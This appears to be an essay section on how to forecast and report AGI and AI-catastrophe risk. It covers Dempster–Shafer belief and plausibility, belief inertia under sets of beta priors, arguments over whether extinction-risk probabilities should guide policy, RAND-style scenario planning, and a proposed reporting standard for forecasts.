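*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends reporting two other numbers alongside a probability. The brief, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a 1970s method for combining evidence.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. In this theory, Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. The Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. You know that two of the six sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you estimate a probability from the three sides you have seen, you get 1/3. As you see more sides, Belief and Plausibility get closer, and they are equal once you have seen all six.

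Lohn writes such an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The worried forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration started with a median of 25%, which could stand for very different states of knowledge:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
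|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first forecaster has all the relevant information and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The second has almost no information either way. The second row shows 25% only because Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. If we split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability rises to about 50%. An almost completely ignorant forecaster's answer of 25% therefore depends on a choice about how to treat ignorance.

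The same method can show where two people disagree. Lohn points out that the sceptics in that study could have had the same Belief in catastrophe as the worried group, although their probability was 250 times lower. If the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree about the strength of the case against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so we can't tell whether they held these views.

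To apply the method to Davidson's 8%, we could start with [0.08, 0.92, 0] and assume that the calculation is 30% reliable. Lohn's way of discounting an unreliable expert turns this into [0.024, 0.276, 0.7], a Belief of 2.4% and a Plausibility of 72%. These numbers make it much clearer that the calculation rules out very little. But the 30% is another guess, because we can't measure how much we don't know about AGI the way we can with a die when we know how many of its six sides we have seen.

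Combining several people's assessments adds a further choice. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe:

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

Both rules multiply the experts' numbers together. In the last two rows, 29% of the total falls on combinations in which one expert expects a catastrophe and the other doesn't. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. If the experts have read the same articles, neither rule is suitable, and Lohn suggests something closer to an average. There are also competing rules for updating such numbers on new evidence. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017)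 shows that the same information can widen a range under one rule and narrow it under another.

Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules is an important shortcoming and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Analysts also have less practice with them than with probabilities. The brief's most useful suggestion, which doesn't depend on any of these rules, is that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

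### When no evidence can narrow the range

If a forecaster avoids choosing among priors by putting all of them into the set, no finite amount of evidence can narrow the range. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* shows how it happens with beta priors, the family that Laplace and Davidson used for unknown success rates.

A beta prior has two parameters, α and β, which work like successes and failures that we pretend to have seen already. After y successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

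(α + y)/(α + β + n)

Laplace's rule has α = 1 and β = 1. Davidson's central prior, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, has α = 1 and β = 299.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule gives heads a 50% chance on the next flip. A beta prior with α = 8,500 and β = 500 starts at 94% and falls only to 9,000/10,000, or 90%. For any record of flips, some beta prior gives any probability we pick between 0 and 1 for the next flip. If the set of priors contains every beta prior, the range of forecasts therefore runs from 0 to 1 no matter how many flips we observe.

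Excluding priors that start from extreme values doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we allow only first-trial probabilities for AGI between 1/1000 and 1/100, Davidson's preferred range, but any number of virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 1,000 virtual successes, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/100.064. A prior with even more virtual successes would stay just as close to 1/100 after thousands of years, so the top of the range never comes down. Years of failure therefore widen the range, because priors with few virtual successes fall quickly and lower the bottom.

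The philosopher James Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities, accepts this result for the coin. He argues that someone who knows nothing about its bias also doesn't know how the flips should change their opinion. Vallinder replies that the problem affects far more than coins. If our set must include every prior the evidence allows, we get the widest possible range for every claim the evidence neither proves nor refutes. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* likewise finds that someone who updates a set in the standard way cannot learn without prior information, however strong the data.

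All the known escapes require some judgement that the evidence doesn't supply. One is to limit α + β, the number of pretend observations. With a limit of 2, the annual chance of AGI after 64 failures is at most 2/66, or 3%. With a limit of 300, which is just enough to include Davidson's central prior, it could be as high as 300/364, or 82%. The person who sets the limit therefore largely sets the answer. (Vallinder suggests limiting only the ratio of α to β, but that isn't enough. In the prior that stayed at 90%, α was just 17 times β.)

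We could also discard any prior that gave the evidence too low a probability. Laplace's rule gave 64 failures in a row a probability of 1.5%, so a 5% threshold would remove it. But if we applied the threshold to each year separately, we would keep Laplace's rule, because it never gave a single year's failure less than a 50% chance. The result therefore depends on whether the evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. Vallinder adds that the order of the evidence can matter too, and that a threshold like this might discard every prior.

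Weights like Halpern's allow learning even when the range stays the same, because evidence can shift weight from one prior to another. Vallinder finds this promising, though someone still has to choose the initial weights. The remaining option is to let people choose a smaller set of priors that seems reasonable to them. That works, but it gives up much of the advantage sets were supposed to have over a single prior, because the choice again goes beyond the evidence.

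A forecaster may not need the whole range. *Bayesian Inference with Partially Specified Priors* observes that people who can't state a precise prior can often say that it is larger than 0.1%. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, that lower bound puts the posterior above 50%. If a decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds some threshold, a bound like this may be enough to make it.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

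All these methods give governments some number to use, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk at all. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar enough has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones hit. No such theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which they describe as a guess.

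A good track record can't justify the guess, because ordinary forecasting scores barely change when a forecaster misjudges a very unlikely event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except for never going below 1%, and who would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence.

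Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to act legitimately, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them a justification they could accept, and that a guess isn't one. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, everyone who would have used them is worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They don't object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, and they favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

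Defenders of forecasting reply that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a policy costs $1 billion and might prevent a loss of $1 trillion. Someone who looks only at expected costs and benefits and rejects the policy is acting as if it has less than a 0.1% chance of preventing the loss. But the rejection implies only an upper limit on that chance. The reply also doesn't address the argument about legitimacy, because a government might privately think the chance is 1% and still be unable to justify the cost to the people who would pay it.

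Another reply is that uncertainty isn't by itself a reason for calm. A reader of the essay asked what could justify its confident claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, and likely to increase the risk, if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader agreed that policies should be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be worthwhile if it is high. This seems right, because unreliable estimates can't justify testing policies only against the low end of the range. The burden of proof might justify it, but that is a principle about government, not a finding about AI.

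Even a reliable probability might not help policymakers much because, as another reader noted, they need to know how much a policy would change the risk. We can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

### Scenarios and triggers

In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do. Planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether such a war is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they are ready.

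Davidson's forecast would count as a scenario at 8%, and probably also at the 1% that cautious inputs give or the 18% that aggressive inputs give. The dispute over the first-trial probability then has little effect on whether a government makes a plan, but it still affects how much the government should spend. Planners also need some idea of probability to decide which scenarios are plausible, since they can't prepare for everything.

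The plan should include triggers for reassessment, which Sarma and colleagues vary by type of policy. Demonstrated AI capabilities should trigger security measures, even before anyone sells the systems. Measured effects on jobs and wages can trigger help for workers, provided that governments build the necessary programmes in advance. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline.

A trigger in this sense prompts a review, not an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them. This plan also takes time, so many of the preparations would come too late if the AI company leaders who expect AGI soonest are right.

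Sarma and colleagues say that the harm could be severe and obvious if AGI comes early and nobody has prepared. They also note that premature regulation does harm that is harder to see, such as research that nobody pursues and start-ups that can't afford to comply. They favour measures that are useful whether or not AGI comes early, including technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. These measures would also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because they would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. The two approaches differ more on measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high.

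Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to be conditional on policy. A minister can do little with a 20% chance of some event, but could base a decision on an estimate of how a particular policy would change that chance.

### A short reporting standard

These proposals differ on what the final number should be, or whether there should be one, but they mostly require similar information from forecasters. The table shows one way to report a forecast, made at the end of 2026, of whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. It starts from Davidson's central prior, with calendar years as trials. The likelihood ratios are only illustrative.

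| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The prior | 2.6%, from a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 70 years without AGI |
| The likelihoods | Progress since 2020 is 20 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, which gives 35% |
| The range under other priors | 16% with a first-trial probability of 1/1000, and 54% with 1/100 |
| What would change the estimate | A year in which time horizons stop growing, four times as probable if AGI won't arrive by 2036, would lower it to 12% |

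A reader who rejects the 1/300 can substitute another prior and keep the rest of the calculation. The table also shows that the likelihood ratio for progress since 2020 is the number that most needs justification. If it could be anything from 5 to 80, the forecast runs from 12% to 68% with the central prior, and from 4% to 83% across all three priors. A forecaster who can't narrow the ratio further should report that range along with the 35%.
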